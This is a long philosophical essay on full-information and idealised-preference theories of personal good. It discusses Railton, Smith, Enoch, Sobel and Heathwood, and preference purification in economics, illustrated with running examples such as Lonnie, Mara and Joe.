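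Railton holds that the reduction basis makes it true that clear liquids are good for Lonnie. This basis includes the state of Lonnie's body, the effects of the available drinks, his present tastes and the tastes he could acquire. Lonnie-Plus wants clear liquids for him because of those facts, but his wanting them does not make them good for Lonnie. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to someone who knows all the relevant physics and concludes that a sample of uranium has a one-in-five chance of decaying at a certain rate. He reaches that figure because of the physics, and his reaching it does not explain why the chance is one in five.

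This departs from the usual full-information account and raises the question of why Railton needs an advisor at all. If dehydration makes water good for Lonnie, an objectivist could say so without mentioning Lonnie-Plus. Railton has to answer that countless facts are true of Lonnie, including his shoe size, and that only those that would move Lonnie-Plus on his behalf bear on his good. The advisor's wants still determine which facts amount to an interest, even though they do not create it.

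### Tad and the 7-Up

Railton thinks that objective interests can explain what happens to people. He imagines Tad, a second traveller in the same state as Lonnie, who wants clear liquids and drinks them. Tad perks up while Lonnie stays listless. Both men did what they wanted, but Tad did better because his wants fitted his interests more closely, whether through luck or through knowing how to treat dehydration. Believing that one's wants fit one's interests is not enough, since Lonnie would still have felt worse even if he had been quite sure that milk was good for him.

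People can also gradually come to want what is in their interests without anyone working out what those interests are. In Railton's story, Lonnie drinks the milk, feels worse, and then sees a sign for 7-Up in a shop window. He drinks two lukewarm bottles because the taste reminds him of home, and a few more that night. In the morning he feels much better. The next time he falls ill abroad he looks for 7-Up, or failing that a local lime soda, or even the mineral water he used to scorn. After several such trips he wants clear liquids when he feels like this and has gone off milk, though he may never learn why.

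Railton argues that something like this must happen fairly often, because creatures whose wants never adjusted to their needs would not have lasted long. His argument is convincing about food and water but less so about careers, and he says himself that the process becomes less reliable as the link between a choice and its results becomes less direct. Lonnie can try a different drink tomorrow, but Mara can't sign twenty leases to find out which one suits her. Railton thinks that people quite often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests, and that a culture can teach wants that conflict with them.

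The story also shows less about A+ than it seems to, because Lonnie learns from feeling better and so comes to want whatever relieves him. A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure is good for people, could tell the same story. Railton must also assume that A+ would usually want A to feel well. That is very plausible for an upset stomach, but less so for someone who shares Freud's attitude to strong painkillers.

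### An example to copy or an advisor to heed

Michael Smith made the same repair to theories of reasons for action. He distinguishes two ways of using an idealised self in the introduction to *Ethics and the A Priori*. On the example model, a person has reason to do what her idealised self would want to do in ideal circumstances. On the advice model, she has reason to do what her idealised self would want her to do in her actual circumstances.

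Smith tests the two models on Watson's squash player, who has lost badly and wants to hit her opponent. Her fully rational self would be calm and would walk over to shake the opponent's hand. If the actual player did the same, she would probably hit her opponent once she was within reach. An advisor who knew how angry she was would want her to leave the court and calm down, and Smith concludes that she has reason to do this.

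The review of *Ethics and the A Priori* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews defends the example model. It points out that the rational self is supposed to be recognisably the player's own, and could set an example suited to her by leaving the court in a dignified way. It adds that some people find advice patronising when they are angry, and would calm down faster if they had someone to live up to. But a calm person who leaves the court only to show an angry one how to do it has already considered what the angry one needs, which is the advisor's job. Whether advice would irritate the player matters only if someone has to give it to her, and on Railton's account nobody does, because A+ only has to want something for A.

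An advisor also needs to know which of the actual person's desires to take as given. Tubert (2016), in *Sound Advice and Internal Reasons*, proposes holding fixed the person's capabilities and her unmotivated desires, meaning those that do not rest on other desires. An advisor to Williams's man with the petrol should accept his desire for gin and correct his desire for what is in the bottle. Mara's advisor would likewise accept her love of independence but could question this particular lease. The advisor would also accept her craving for cigarettes, but only as something to plan around.

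Tubert's restriction to what a person is capable of makes sense for advice, since it is pointless to advise someone to fly to work by flapping her arms. But something can be good for a person even if she can't do it. It would be good for a paralysed man to walk, although nobody would advise him to. It would also be good for the squash player to shake hands calmly, even if walking over now would be a disaster.

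### Whether the repair is complete

Robert Johnson, a critic of Smith, describes the fallacy as overlooking how the thing to be explained depends on the two halves of the "if ... would" statement meant to explain it. In a 1997 paper he objected that the advice model avoids the fallacy only by giving up the link between reasons and motivation, an objection Tubert quotes at length. The rational squash player doesn't want to leave the court, because she isn't angry, and the actual player may not want to leave either. The advisor wants the actual player to leave, but that is a desire about what someone else does, so there may be nobody who wants to do what the player supposedly has reason to do.

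Tubert replies that the player already has some motive, because the advisor has to work from her unmotivated desires. The player presumably does not want to injure anyone, and that desire could move her to leave the court if she saw what was about to happen. This is a good reply for most cases, but it moves the account back towards Williams, since the advice now depends on what the player already cares about. The drawback of letting A+ want things for A that A+ does not want for himself is therefore that the good thing need not appeal to anyone who would actually receive it.

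The fallacy can also recur if the advisor has to talk to the person. Hyun (2015), in *Internalism, Ideal Advisors and the Conditional Fallacy*, criticises the philosopher Kate Manne's account, on which a person has a reason to do something only if she would be at least somewhat motivated to do it after an ideal advisor had reasoned with her. Hyun imagines Ms. Introvert, who is lonely and would love to see an old friend, but any conversation exhausts her for weeks. She has an excellent reason to ring the friend, but after talking to the advisor she would not want to ring anybody. Another character, Mrs. Prideful, becomes too depressed to want food when she meets someone far more rational than she is, so meeting the advisor would take away her desire for a snack.

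These cases cause trouble for one way of completing Railton's account, though they do not affect A+, who never meets A. Shemmer arrives at this version after finding fault with simpler ones. Shemmer first takes literally the idea that A+ wants A to want something. Lonnie would then suddenly want mineral water, for no reason connected with anything he knew or had planned, and it would be odd to wish that on anyone. If A+ instead imagines A with all the relevant information, the difference between A and A+ disappears. Shemmer therefore supposes that A learns only what A+ wants for him. But Mrs. Prideful would lose her appetite if she learned even that.

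A simpler change would be to ask what A+ would want to happen to A, whatever A himself comes to want. This would also handle the case of an insomniac, for whom sleep is good but wanting it keeps him awake. His informed self might well want him to sleep but not to want sleep.

### What the father wants for his sons

Nothing so far guarantees that the advisor wants what is good for the actual person. Shemmer points out that if John wants his neighbour to clean their shared path more often, this shows something about John's goals but not about what is good for the neighbour. An informed self who wanted leisure for himself and drudgery for his actual self might be spiteful. We could require A+ to be benevolent, but being benevolent to someone means wanting what is good for him, and what is good for him is what the account was supposed to explain.

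Railton's instruction that A+ imagine himself in A's place solves part of this problem. A+ would have to do the drudgery himself, so he has a motive to avoid it even if he feels no special kindness towards A. The instruction doesn't help when the advisor is too generous.

The philosopher Mark Overvold described a man who wants above all to send his four sons to an expensive college. He is not rich, but he has a large life insurance policy. After careful thought he kills himself and makes it look like an accident, and the sons go on to college and happy lives. In *Preferentism and Self-Sacrifice* (2011), Heathwood adds that the father would otherwise have had a long and satisfying life, and that he knew this vividly when he chose. He has sacrificed himself for his sons if anyone ever has. But a theory that equates what is best for a person with what he most wants when fully informed cannot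 say so:

1. An act is a self-sacrifice only if the person does it voluntarily, knows what he is doing, and could have done something better for himself.
2. If he acts voluntarily, he does what he most wants to do.
3. If he is also fully informed, then on this theory what he most wants is best for him.
4. So he could not have done anything better for himself, and his act is not a sacrifice.

The argument applies to every sacrifice. It also applies to Railton's account, because the father's informed self, in the father's position, would still love the boys and want the same thing.

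Overvold's solution was to count only desires that involve the person himself. Heathwood objects that this leaves out too much. If someone's strongest desire tonight is for her team to win, and it does, then surely something has gone well for her. Not everyone will agree about the team, but a parent's desires for his children are harder to dismiss.

Heathwood prefers to compare the father's possible lives by adding up how far each would satisfy the desires he would have while living it, rather than by asking him which life he wants. The long life satisfies far more, despite some recurring regret about the college, so this account correctly treats his death as a real sacrifice. It also needs no advisor and gives no special weight to a person's view of her life as a whole. In this simple form, it would recommend Parfit's addictive drug.

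### David and the music festival

Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, argues that the account fails however we suppose that the advisor reaches an answer. David, like Lonnie, is miserable abroad. He feels like turning on the radio, which has only boring news, and he does not know that there is a music festival near his apartment. Suppose that listening to music is good for him in itself. Zhuang asks how we could tell that David-Plus would want him to go, and finds a problem with each possible answer:

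- We cannot tell. Then the account depends on personal desires that it does not explain, and what is good for David comes down to what David thinks is good for him, which is circular.
- We can tell because David already loves music. Then his good depends on his present desires and is not independent of his state of mind. The explanation also leaves out people who have never heard music but would love it.
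- We can tell because David-Plus would love music. Then the advice has no force for an actual David who feels nothing for it.

The charge of circularity is the weakest of the three. Lonnie was dehydrated even though he could not tell that he was. Wiland (2000) similarly argues in *Good advice and rational action* that people cannot know what their fully rational selves would advise and so take advice only from other people. That makes the account hard to use, but not circular. Zhuang anticipates this reply and insists that the account still rests on what David thinks is good for him. But David-Plus only has to want David to go to the festival. The account would be circular if David-Plus first had to work out what was good for David, as a benevolent advisor would.

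The complaint about present desires rests on a misunderstanding of what Railton meant by independence. He requires that a person's interests not depend on what anyone thinks they are, but they can depend on what the person is like. In the same way, a person's weight depends on what he has eaten but not on what he believes he weighs. David's love of music is part of what he is like, so his interests can depend on it.

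The worry about force is more serious, although the example makes it look worse than it is. If David would be bored all evening, David-Plus knows this and has no reason to send him. If the second song would win him over, then the David sitting by the radio is already capable of enjoying the music. The difficult case is a David who would love the music only after years of listening, or after becoming a rather different person. Railton says that someone who wonders whether a thing is good for him would give weight to learning what his informed self wanted, and allows that this may be "merely psychological". But David wants to turn on the radio and isn't wondering whether anything is good for him.

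### Mara-Plus

Mara-Plus is fully rational and could keep a packet of cigarettes in a drawer without touching it. If Mara did the same, she would smoke them all within days. As an advisor, Mara-Plus would therefore want Mara to throw the packet away.

The café is a harder case because Mara-Plus must compare whole lives, and the doubts about whether anyone could do that apply to her too. But she need not share the tastes of the woman who has run a café happily for ten years. She has to consider what the lease would do to Mara as she is now. She might want Mara to sign anyway, if a year of independence would mean enough to Mara. Or she might prefer that Mara first spend her annual leave working in someone else's café, which Mara-Plus doesn't need to do.

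Mara-Plus might also want Mara to stay on the ward because the patients would suffer without her. That would make staying admirable without making it good for Mara, so we would have to set this want aside. We could do so by asking whether Mara-Plus would still choose the ward if an equally good nurse were ready to take Mara's place. The same test works for Overvold's father, who would not want to die if someone else had paid the fees. But being needed may be part of what Mara gets out of nursing, and she is no longer needed once we imagine a replacement. We would then be committing the conditional fallacy again.

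## Why count informed wants instead of actual ones

Mara-Plus knows the rent, the hours and how Mara would cope with both. This would help her if she were judging whether the café was good for Mara. But on most full-information accounts, what she wants makes the café good or bad for Mara. She has no answer to get right, so it is hard to see why she needed the information.

*Why idealize?* (Enoch, 2005) uses this puzzle to challenge any theory that explains what is good, or what people have reason to do, by how an improved version of a person would react.

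### The watch

Someone who wants to know the time can make her watch more reliable by changing the battery or cleaning the mechanism. This works because the time does not depend on what her watch shows. Enoch asks us to imagine that it did, so that a reading of ten past four made it ten past four. In a passage that Sobel quotes, he writes that "whatever the reading would be, that would be the right reading." Nobody would then have reason to change the battery to make the watch more reliable.

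Subjectivists think a person's wants make things good for her. If so, Mara's ill-informed want for the café seems no more capable of being wrong than the imaginary watch. Information would improve her wants if they were a way of detecting what was already good for her, but then some things would be good for her whether or not she wanted them, and subjectivism would be false.

Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to count people's actual wants, but doing so gives hopeless answers about loss-making cafés and bottles of petrol. Counting informed wants gives better answers, but he thinks the only good reasons for doing so are ones a subjectivist can't accept. Subjectivists need a counterargument to answer his objection to informed wants, whereas his objection to actual wants rests on intuitions about cases. Sobel remarks that Enoch and critics like him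 treat the objection to actual wants as obvious.

### What Enoch rejects and what he concedes

A subjectivist might say that getting the right answers is reason enough to count informed wants. Enoch replies that many different theories could be made to fit our judgments about cases, so a theory needs something else in its favour. Sobel doubts that subjectivists chose informed wants to get the answers they liked, because nobody can say much about what a fully informed person would want, and anyone choosing a theory for its answers would have picked a more predictable one. This defends subjectivists against the charge of bad faith, but an honestly chosen theory can still lack a rationale.

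The American philosopher David Lewis appealed instead to how people already justify their opinions about what is good. When we are unsure about something, we try to imagine it more fully, and we trust our wants most when we know the thing well. Mara needs no advice about whether to take sugar in her coffee, because she has tried it both ways. Enoch accepts that people do this, but thinks they do it because they believe, perhaps falsely, that imagining a thing fully helps them detect value it has whether or not they want it. That may be true of people choosing a career, but it is less plausible for a choice like Mara's.

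A subjectivist could also propose revising ordinary thinking about value. She could admit that it assumes some things are good independently of our wants, drop that assumption, and keep the habit of trusting informed wants. Enoch concedes that his arguments don't count against this proposal. He officially concludes only that revisionary theories are the ones likely to be able to justify idealisation. Sobel points out that Brandt, Lewis, Williams and Railton all offered their theories in this spirit, so the concession covers much of what Enoch seemed to be attacking.

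Still, if people used to imagine things vividly in order to detect independent value, and there is none, the reviser has to give them a new reason to keep doing it.

### Wanting the thing as it is

Sobel thinks there is a reason to count informed wants instead of actual ones, and that Enoch overlooked it. He describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart but doesn't realise that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be miserable. She wants the marriage she imagines, which she can't have. With more information, she could form a desire about the marriage she would actually get.

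On this view, the information should be accurate about what the option would be like. What the marriage would be like is a fact about the marriage, and stating it does not presuppose that the marriage is good or bad for her. Sobel compares the precautions in an ice-cream test. The designers need not know which flavour the taster will prefer, or even which one she is eating. They take each precaution because it gives her a more accurate idea of the flavour.

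This answer works well for cases like the watch, where someone already wants a thing but has the wrong idea of it. It works less well for pineapple, which Sobel has never tasted and does not want. Tasting it would give him a new desire rather than redirect one he already had. He could say that he is indifferent only to pineapple as he wrongly imagines it, but not if he has never thought about pineapple.

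A subjectivist might also ask why it matters whether a desire fits its object. Sobel admits that the woman does, in an ordinary sense, want to marry her sweetheart. He adds that when people find out what they have committed themselves to, they say they did not "really" want it, but Korsgaard's warning about what people hide in the word "really" applies here too. He also says that it would look arbitrary to favour desires that fit their objects badly. He is right, but a subjectivist could give both kinds of desire equal weight. At this point, Sobel's case for preferring the informed desire depends on whether the reader shares his sense that it is more truly a desire for the thing.

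Sobel's attack on the other half of Enoch's position depends less on intuition. Enoch thinks that actual wants are the natural starting point because subjectivists want a person's good to engage her as she is. Sobel replies that visitors to a town ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange for a visitor to refuse to ask because the wants she would form on hearing the answer seemed alien to her. Counting every actual want also means counting those a person wishes she did not have, such as Mara's craving for cigarettes, so it is a poor way to make sure that Mara's good is not alien to her.

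That argument succeeds, but it does not show that informed wants are always better. Vivid knowledge of ten different lives might change the visitor in a way that a restaurant recommendation does not.

One objection is that the visitor already wanted a good dinner before she asked anyone, so the local person has only told her how to get one. Sobel replies that Enoch cannot raise this objection. The philosopher Donald Hubin had proposed counting only what people actually want for its own sake and using information to find the means. Enoch answered that Hubin, too, had to explain why some desires count and others do not. Sobel's reply is a fair answer to Enoch, but someone who agrees with Hubin can still raise the objection.

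Enoch was not persuaded. He begins his rejoinder, *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, by observing that philosophers who base normative facts on our responses rarely count all our actual responses, and privilege some of them instead. Sobel has described a way in which informed desires are better than others, but this meets the original challenge only if a subjectivist has reason to care about that advantage.

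Kauppinen, in *Fittingness and Idealization*, thinks Sobel's reply is at best part of the answer, because it explains only why theories of well-being appeal to information, not why a theory of moral value might appeal to an impartial spectator. Kauppinen offers a more general rationale, taken from Hume and Adam Smith. People who act on their uncorrected reactions get into what they themselves consider trouble, such as ill health, a broken marriage or "garish wallpaper". They learn to correct their reactions, and they treat as authoritative whatever point of view most reliably keeps them out of that trouble.

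This rationale does not assume any value independent of what people want. Where a person's own good is concerned, however, the trouble is largely that she gets things she later finds she does not want. If Mara gathers information to be less dissatisfied in five years, her informed want is again an indicator, here of how satisfied she will be. Someone who counts only actual wants could agree with all of this and add that her later satisfaction was what mattered from the start.

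### Coherence and colour

Dorsey argues that critics and defenders of idealisation have both failed to see that it can play different roles in a subjectivist theory. Most subjectivists use it to decide whose wants determine Mara's good, but we can also use it to work out what Mara values. Dorsey thinks that her good depends on what she values as she actually is. But a passing attraction to the café does not show that she values running one, especially if she recoils from the idea a day later. To find out, we have to ask what she would favour after considering how the café might turn out and removing the worst conflicts among her attitudes. While those conflicts remain, it may be unclear what she values.

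The watch example doesn't count against this use of idealisation, which is meant to identify correctly what Mara values. But Bosanquet's difficulty remains. If Mara loves both independence and security, she can become coherent by giving up some of either. Dorsey asks for only minimal coherence, so an interpreter has less room to impose his own choice, but many of Mara's conflicts will remain. Another problem arises if valuing a thing requires some favourable attitude to it now as well as after reflection. Pineapple would then not be good for someone who has never wanted any, however much he would love it.

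Jurjako, in *Normative reasons*, answers Enoch with a comparison to colour. Suppose that being red is just a matter of looking red to people. We still count a red car as red when it looks brown under a street lamp, because we go by how it looks in daylight to people with normal sight. We can say this and still hold that redness is only a way of looking, as long as we distinguish how the car appears on some occasion from how it is. Jurjako thinks that theories of reasons that can draw this distinction can answer Enoch's objection.

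The comparison shows that a theory based on our reactions can discount some of them. But daylight and normal sight are ordinary conditions, and we do not ask what colour the car would be to someone who could see every wavelength. The equivalent for wants would be Mara after a night's sleep, sober and knowing the correct rent, so consulting Mara-Plus would need a further argument.

### Doing without informed wants

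Other subjectivists reject Enoch's assumption that actual wants give hopeless answers. Murphy (1999), in *The Simple Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, had already argued that no one had given a good reason for moving from actual desires to informed ones, and that a false belief behind a desire is no reason to discount it. Lin (2021), who is not a subjectivist, describes in *Philosopher Spotlight* his paper arguing that subjectivists need not idealise. Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, shows in detail how a theory based on actual desires can deal with people who want what harms them.

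He begins by counting only what a person wants for its own sake. This removes many mistakes, because false beliefs often affect only what people want as a means to something else.

Some desires for things in themselves also lead to disaster. Heathwood's example is a thirsty person who drinks from a river without knowing that it is polluted. He distinguishes two questions about the drink:

- Is it good in itself for her? It is if, of two lives exactly alike except that one contains the satisfied thirst, she is better off in that one.
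- Is it good for her all things considered? It is if the life she would lead after drinking is better for her than the life she would lead otherwise.

As with Overvold's father, he compares the lives by the desires she would have in each, subtracting the total strength of the frustrated desires from that of the satisfied ones. Suppose her thirst has a strength of 5, and being ill would frustrate desires totaling 40 in strength. If she drinks, the total is 5 minus 40, or −35. If she stays thirsty and everything else goes as before, it is −5. Drinking is good in itself for her because it quenches her thirst, but it leaves her 30 worse off all things considered. Drinking was bad for her because it made her ill. Her ignorance explains why she drank, but it doesn't enter into the calculation.

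Drinking the polluted water was good for her in one way, because it relieved her thirst. If the same water had done her no harm, few people would deny that she was better off for drinking it.

Heathwood's method also works in cases where giving someone more information would not. A weak-willed man may prefer to stay at home even though he knows he ought to see a dentist. He already has the relevant facts, so informing him may not change his preference. Adding up his satisfactions and frustrations gives the right answer, that he should go, because the toothache he would otherwise have would frustrate his desires far more than an hour in the dentist's chair.

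The method can explain Sobel's pineapple too, because a person's actual desires include those he will have later. If he eats the pineapple and loves it, he wants the taste while he is eating, so it benefits him then. Likewise, the woman who marries her sweetheart will have many actual desires that her marriage frustrates.

If we count desires over a whole life, we have to decide what to do when they change. Heathwood imagines wanting rock and roll on his fiftieth birthday for most of his life, then coming to prefer easy listening a week before the party. Playing rock and roll would do him no good, although he wanted it for much longer. Brandt eventually gave up desire theories because he thought they could not deal with such cases. Heathwood instead counts a desire only if it is satisfied while the person still has it. He adds that turning to informed desires would not help, since a fully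 informed person can also change her mind.

Future desires raise a further difficulty, which Lin discusses in connection with reasons for action. What Mara will want in ten years depends partly on whether she signs the lease, so we need to know which of her possible future desires should influence her decision now. Heathwood judges each possible life by the desires the person would have in it, so his method favours Parfit's daily injections.

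In a later paper, *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) changes the theory to exclude such cases by distinguishing two senses of "desire". In one, a person wants something if she is disposed to try to get it. In the other, she wants it if it genuinely attracts or appeals to her. On this view, only desires in the second sense affect her well-being. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who is disposed to turn on any radio he finds turned off. If nothing about doing this appeals to him, he gains nothing by it on Heathwood's view. Similarly, Parfit's addict may reach for the syringe each morning without finding it appealing.

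Heathwood also describes a smoker who spends a month quitting. The smoker craves cigarettes almost constantly, but because he fears cancer, he wants even more not to smoke. He gets what he most wants at every moment, yet the month is wretched, and at the end of it he dies of an unrelated brain aneurysm. It seems he would have been better off smoking. A defender of informed wants can explain this, because if the man had known he was about to die, he might not have wanted to quit. Heathwood's explanation doesn't need the extra information. He says cigarettes attracted the man all month, while going without them never did, even though he was determined to do it.

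Heathwood's explanation has the advantage that the smoker could have confirmed it himself. He could tell that he longed for a cigarette and took no pleasure in refusing one, whereas nobody could have told him about the aneurysm. But Enoch's question to Hubin also applies to Heathwood, who also counts only some desires. Heathwood can answer that he is only saying which sense of "desire" belongs in a desire theory. Sobel and Dorsey answer similarly that some apparent cases of wanting or valuing a thing are not real cases. So a theory that avoids idealisation must still select among a person's wants, though its selection may be easier to defend.

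False beliefs cause more trouble for one version of Heathwood's theory. In the 2006 paper he proposes that a person benefits whenever she wants something and believes she has it. He wanted to exclude desires about remote matters, as in Parfit's example of meeting a sick stranger on a train and hoping he would recover. It seems wrong that the stranger's recovery makes Parfit better off if he never hears of it, and on Heathwood's proposal it doesn't. But the proposal also implies that if Mara's accountant hid her losses from her for the rest of her life, she would have been just as well off as if she had really run a successful café. Lin rejects the underlying assumption that people whose experiences are the same must be equally well off. He appeals to the experience machine, an imaginary device that gives its user a perfectly convincing simulation of reality. The disagreement is over whether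 someone living contentedly in such a machine is missing anything.

### Informed wants as evidence

An objectivist can say that information makes Mara a better judge of what is good for her, which does not depend on what she wants. Cleaning a watch similarly makes it a better guide to the time. Gilabert is an objectivist, and so is Richard Kraut, an American philosopher who thinks that people flourish by developing and exercising their natural powers. On this view, what Mara would want if she were fully informed is at best evidence of what is good for her.

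Objectivists can treat informed wants as evidence of what is good for a person, so in awkward cases they can say that the evidence is misleading. Rawls had to accept that counting blades of grass was good for the man who would want nothing else even with all the facts. An objectivist can say that the man's informed want is a bad guide to what is good for him. The same goes for the father in Overvold's example, whose informed want to die for his sons shows how much he loves them rather than what would benefit him.

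Objectivists hold that what is good for people does not depend on their wants, so they also need to explain why informed wants should match it even roughly. One possible explanation is that someone who knows an activity well may notice what is worthwhile in it, as an experienced nurse sees things in the work that a visitor would miss. But she also gets used to the work and makes friends there, which might make her want to continue even if it was doing her no good. To tell whether she wants to continue because she sees what is worthwhile or because of habit and friendship, an objectivist needs an independent idea of what makes nursing worthwhile.

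Lin rejects subjectivism mainly because, he argues, nearly all subjectivist theories have implausible implications about newborn infants. A newborn can plausibly be well or badly off, but it has few of the attitudes that subjectivists rely on. Idealisation helps little, because a fully informed being would hardly count as a newborn. Lin is inclined to accept an objective list, but he thinks it should probably include something like getting what one wants or achieving one's goals. An objectivist of this kind can treat Mara's wish for independence as evidence that independence is worth having, and can also count fulfilling that wish as one of the things that make her life go well.

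### Mara's beans

Suppose Mara grows a row of runner beans every summer because her mother expects her to, and finds it a chore. Neither of them knows that her grandfather spent thirty years breeding the variety, or that it now grows nowhere else. If Mara knew, she would want to keep the variety alive for its own sake. If she grows the beans for twenty summers without learning this, has their survival been good for her?

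On a simple full-information account, the beans' survival has benefited Mara, because she would want it if she knew the facts. The benefit may not have been worth twenty years of weeding, but it still counts. Railton's version needs one more step, because Mara-Plus has to say what she would want for a Mara who never finds out. She might well still want the beans to survive, as people want their children to thrive after they themselves are dead.

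Heathwood would deny that Mara has benefited. On every wet Sunday in June she has wanted to be indoors, and she has had no desire for the beans to survive. He holds that fulfilling a want she would have had only in other circumstances does not necessarily benefit her.

Objectivists could answer either way. If their list of goods includes achievement, keeping a rare plant alive may count as one, but most people would hesitate to credit Mara with an achievement she knows nothing about. Someone with Kraut's view would ask whether gardening had developed any of her powers, and resentful weeding probably has not. Mara would care about the beans if she knew their history, which is some evidence that they are worth caring about, but it might show only that she was fond of her grandfather.

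Now suppose that Mara's mother finds the grandfather's notebook in the attic and gives it to her. Mara reads it and is very glad she never let the beans die out. All three sides can agree that the notebook was good for her. Heathwood can say that she now has something she wants. An objectivist can say that she has learned something and can take up her grandfather's work knowingly. A full-information theorist can say that she has come to appreciate a good she had all along. They still disagree about whether the beans' survival was doing her any good during the twenty summers before. Mara's gladness does not settle this, because she could be glad that the beans survived without thinking that their survival had been good for her.

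## Whether idealised preferences belong to the actual person

When Mara read her grandfather's notebook, she might have said that she had really wanted to keep the beans alive all along. Taken literally, that is false, because for twenty summers she wanted to be indoors. But there is some truth in it, because Mara was the kind of person who would respond to the notebook as she did. A neighbour with no interest in gardening or in her grandfather would have handed it back.

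People who say that someone "really wants" a thing may be making any of four claims:

1. She has the preference already, though she does not recognise it or act on it.
2. She does not have it yet, but she is disposed to form it, given what she is like now.
3. An improved version of her would have it.
4. It has authority for her, so she would be making a mistake about her own life if she ignored it.

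One of these claims can be true when another is false. Mara certainly craves cigarettes, but the craving may have no authority for her. She had no hidden wish to save the beans, but she was disposed to form one. An improved version of Mara, with a better ear and twenty years of lessons, would want to own a cello, but that doesn't help the actual Mara decide what to do with her savings.

Berlin objected to inferring that a person secretly wants what an improved version of them would choose. An idealised preference might still matter to Mara even if she doesn't secretly hold it, but something else would then have to connect it to her.

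### Joe and SuperReasoner

Economists have a strong motive for believing in hidden preferences. They have traditionally judged how well off people are by whether their preferences are satisfied, and have inferred those preferences from their choices. This method fails when choices depend on things that should not matter. In one field experiment, workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later. Whatever the time of delivery, they were more likely to pick something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar, if they chose in the late afternoon rather than just after lunch. They were probably hungrier by then, but that is a poor reason to want a different snack next week. We cannot tell from the experiment which snack they really preferred.

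Many economists treat such inconsistencies as mistakes and try to work out what the person would have chosen without them, an approach usually called preference purification. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised it in their book *Nudge*, want to make people better off "as judged by themselves", by which they mean judged by the choices people would make with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

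Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, argue that this approach treats each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell that distorts its choices. In their example, Joe takes whichever of cream cake and fruit is at the front of a cafeteria counter, and would pay a little extra to have it. The manager would like to arrange the counter to suit his real preference. To do so, she has to imagine SuperReasoner, who has Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and access to everything ever published, but is otherwise exactly like Joe. She then has to work out whether SuperReasoner's choice would still depend on where the cake was.

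Preference purification assumes that it would not. Infante and colleagues argue that it might:

1. SuperReasoner knows exactly how much the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake.
2. To rank them, he also has to decide how much health matters compared with enjoyment.
3. More facts and faster reasoning need not settle that, and nobody has described a method of reasoning that would.
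4. If his reasoning leaves the question open, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is at the front.
5. He breaks no rule of good reasoning by following that inclination.

If a rational person must have a settled preference between any two things, SuperReasoner would have to adopt one, arbitrarily if necessary. But Joe has not adopted that preference, and Infante and colleagues say that it is latent in him only in "the most tenuous sense".

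The inner rational agent is a descendant of Plato's reasoning part and Kant's proper self. Plato's reasoning part had its own aim, the good, and Kant's proper self had the moral law. SuperReasoner has only Joe's tastes to reason from, and they don't settle the matter.

A defender might identify the inner agent with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists often distinguish from fast, automatic thinking. Infante and colleagues reply that reflective thinking evolved later and seems mainly to help when automatic thinking runs into difficulty, so we have no reason to expect it to produce a full set of preferences on its own. It might have become independent since then, but the economists need some evidence that it has.

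Some hidden preferences are much less doubtful. Energy companies sell the same product under different tariffs, and customers often fail to pick the cheapest because the tariffs are complicated. Infante and colleagues accept that these customers really prefer to pay less. The options can be ranked by price, regardless of how anyone sees them. The same is true of Mara's preference for a lower rent on the same premises. Her choice between the café and the ward is more like the choice between cake and fruit.

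### Joe at the mirror

Daniel Hausman, an American philosopher who defends preference purification in some cases, replied that purification doesn't require an inner agent. Suppose Joe cares about his health and appearance in general, and deeply regrets his occasional sugar binges. This is good evidence that health and appearance matter more to him than sweets. We can conclude that he has an underlying preference for fruit without supposing that anything inside him has weighed all the considerations.

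In *‘On the Econ within’* (2016), Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden reply that by an inner rational agent they mean only an assumed capacity to reach, by error-free reasoning, preferences that stay the same across settings, not a little person inside Joe. They think Hausman still assumes this capacity, and they add detail to the story of Joe to show why. Joe also believes that small pleasures matter and that people can be too slavish about their resolutions. Standing at the mirror, not hungry, he regrets the cake. But if he had reached the till without enough money for cake, he might equally have regretted having to eat the fruit. To call the cake a mistake, we have to side with Joe at the mirror against Joe at the counter. Asking him which is his true self may not help, because his answer could depend on where we ask him.

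Whether Joe regrets choosing fruit as well as choosing cake depends on Joe. Infante and colleagues describe a man with no settled view. Many people are like him, but others regret their binges at breakfast, at work and in the cafeteria queue, and their resolve fails only when the cake is within reach. It seems right to say that such a person already prefers fruit. This describes a pattern in what he thinks and feels, which does not require a faultless reasoner behind it. So Hausman may be right about some people, but we cannot assume before looking that everyone has a settled preference on every question.

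Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, restates the objection as a dilemma. If informed preferences are actual attitudes, psychology gives no general reason to think people have them. If they are merely hypothetical, it is unclear what they have to do with anyone's welfare.

Fumagalli answers the first half by saying that a preference counts as informed if it meets certain conditions, such as resting on accurate information about the options and being consistent with the person's other preferences. These conditions apply to the preference regardless of how it was formed. Similarly, we can call a sentence grammatical without supposing that the speaker consulted a grammar book.

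This removes the need for an inner agent, but it also weakens the claim. Saying that Mara has an informed preference for cheaper premises now means that she would prefer them if she had accurate information, so a lot depends on Fumagalli's answer to the other half of the dilemma. He argues that people tend to do better when they get what they would want with good information and consistent preferences. Ill-informed preferences can keep people from reaching their own goals, and someone with circular preferences can pay for a series of exchanges and end up with what he started with and less money than before.

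Both points are true, but the one about information concerns how well people achieve goals they already have. It links an informed preference to Mara when the facts would help her get something she wants, but not when they would create the preference from nothing.

Infante and colleagues offer economists a way to avoid the issue. A model of unemployment may require every job seeker to have one address, so the economist assigns one to people who have two homes or none. An official who needs a single ranking of Joe's options could likewise make one up, but she would have to stop claiming that it was Joe's own judgment.

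### From informing someone to changing her

Mara may be disposed to want something she has never thought of, just as a glass that nobody has ever dropped is fragile because of what it is like now. *The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) treats purified preferences, the ones a person would have if she were rational, roughly as dispositions of this kind. On this view, they count as hers because they are connected to the motives she has now, in Williams's broad sense. But what a thing would do after enough changes isn't always something it is disposed to do now. A tumbler isn't a magnifying glass just because someone could grind it into a lens.

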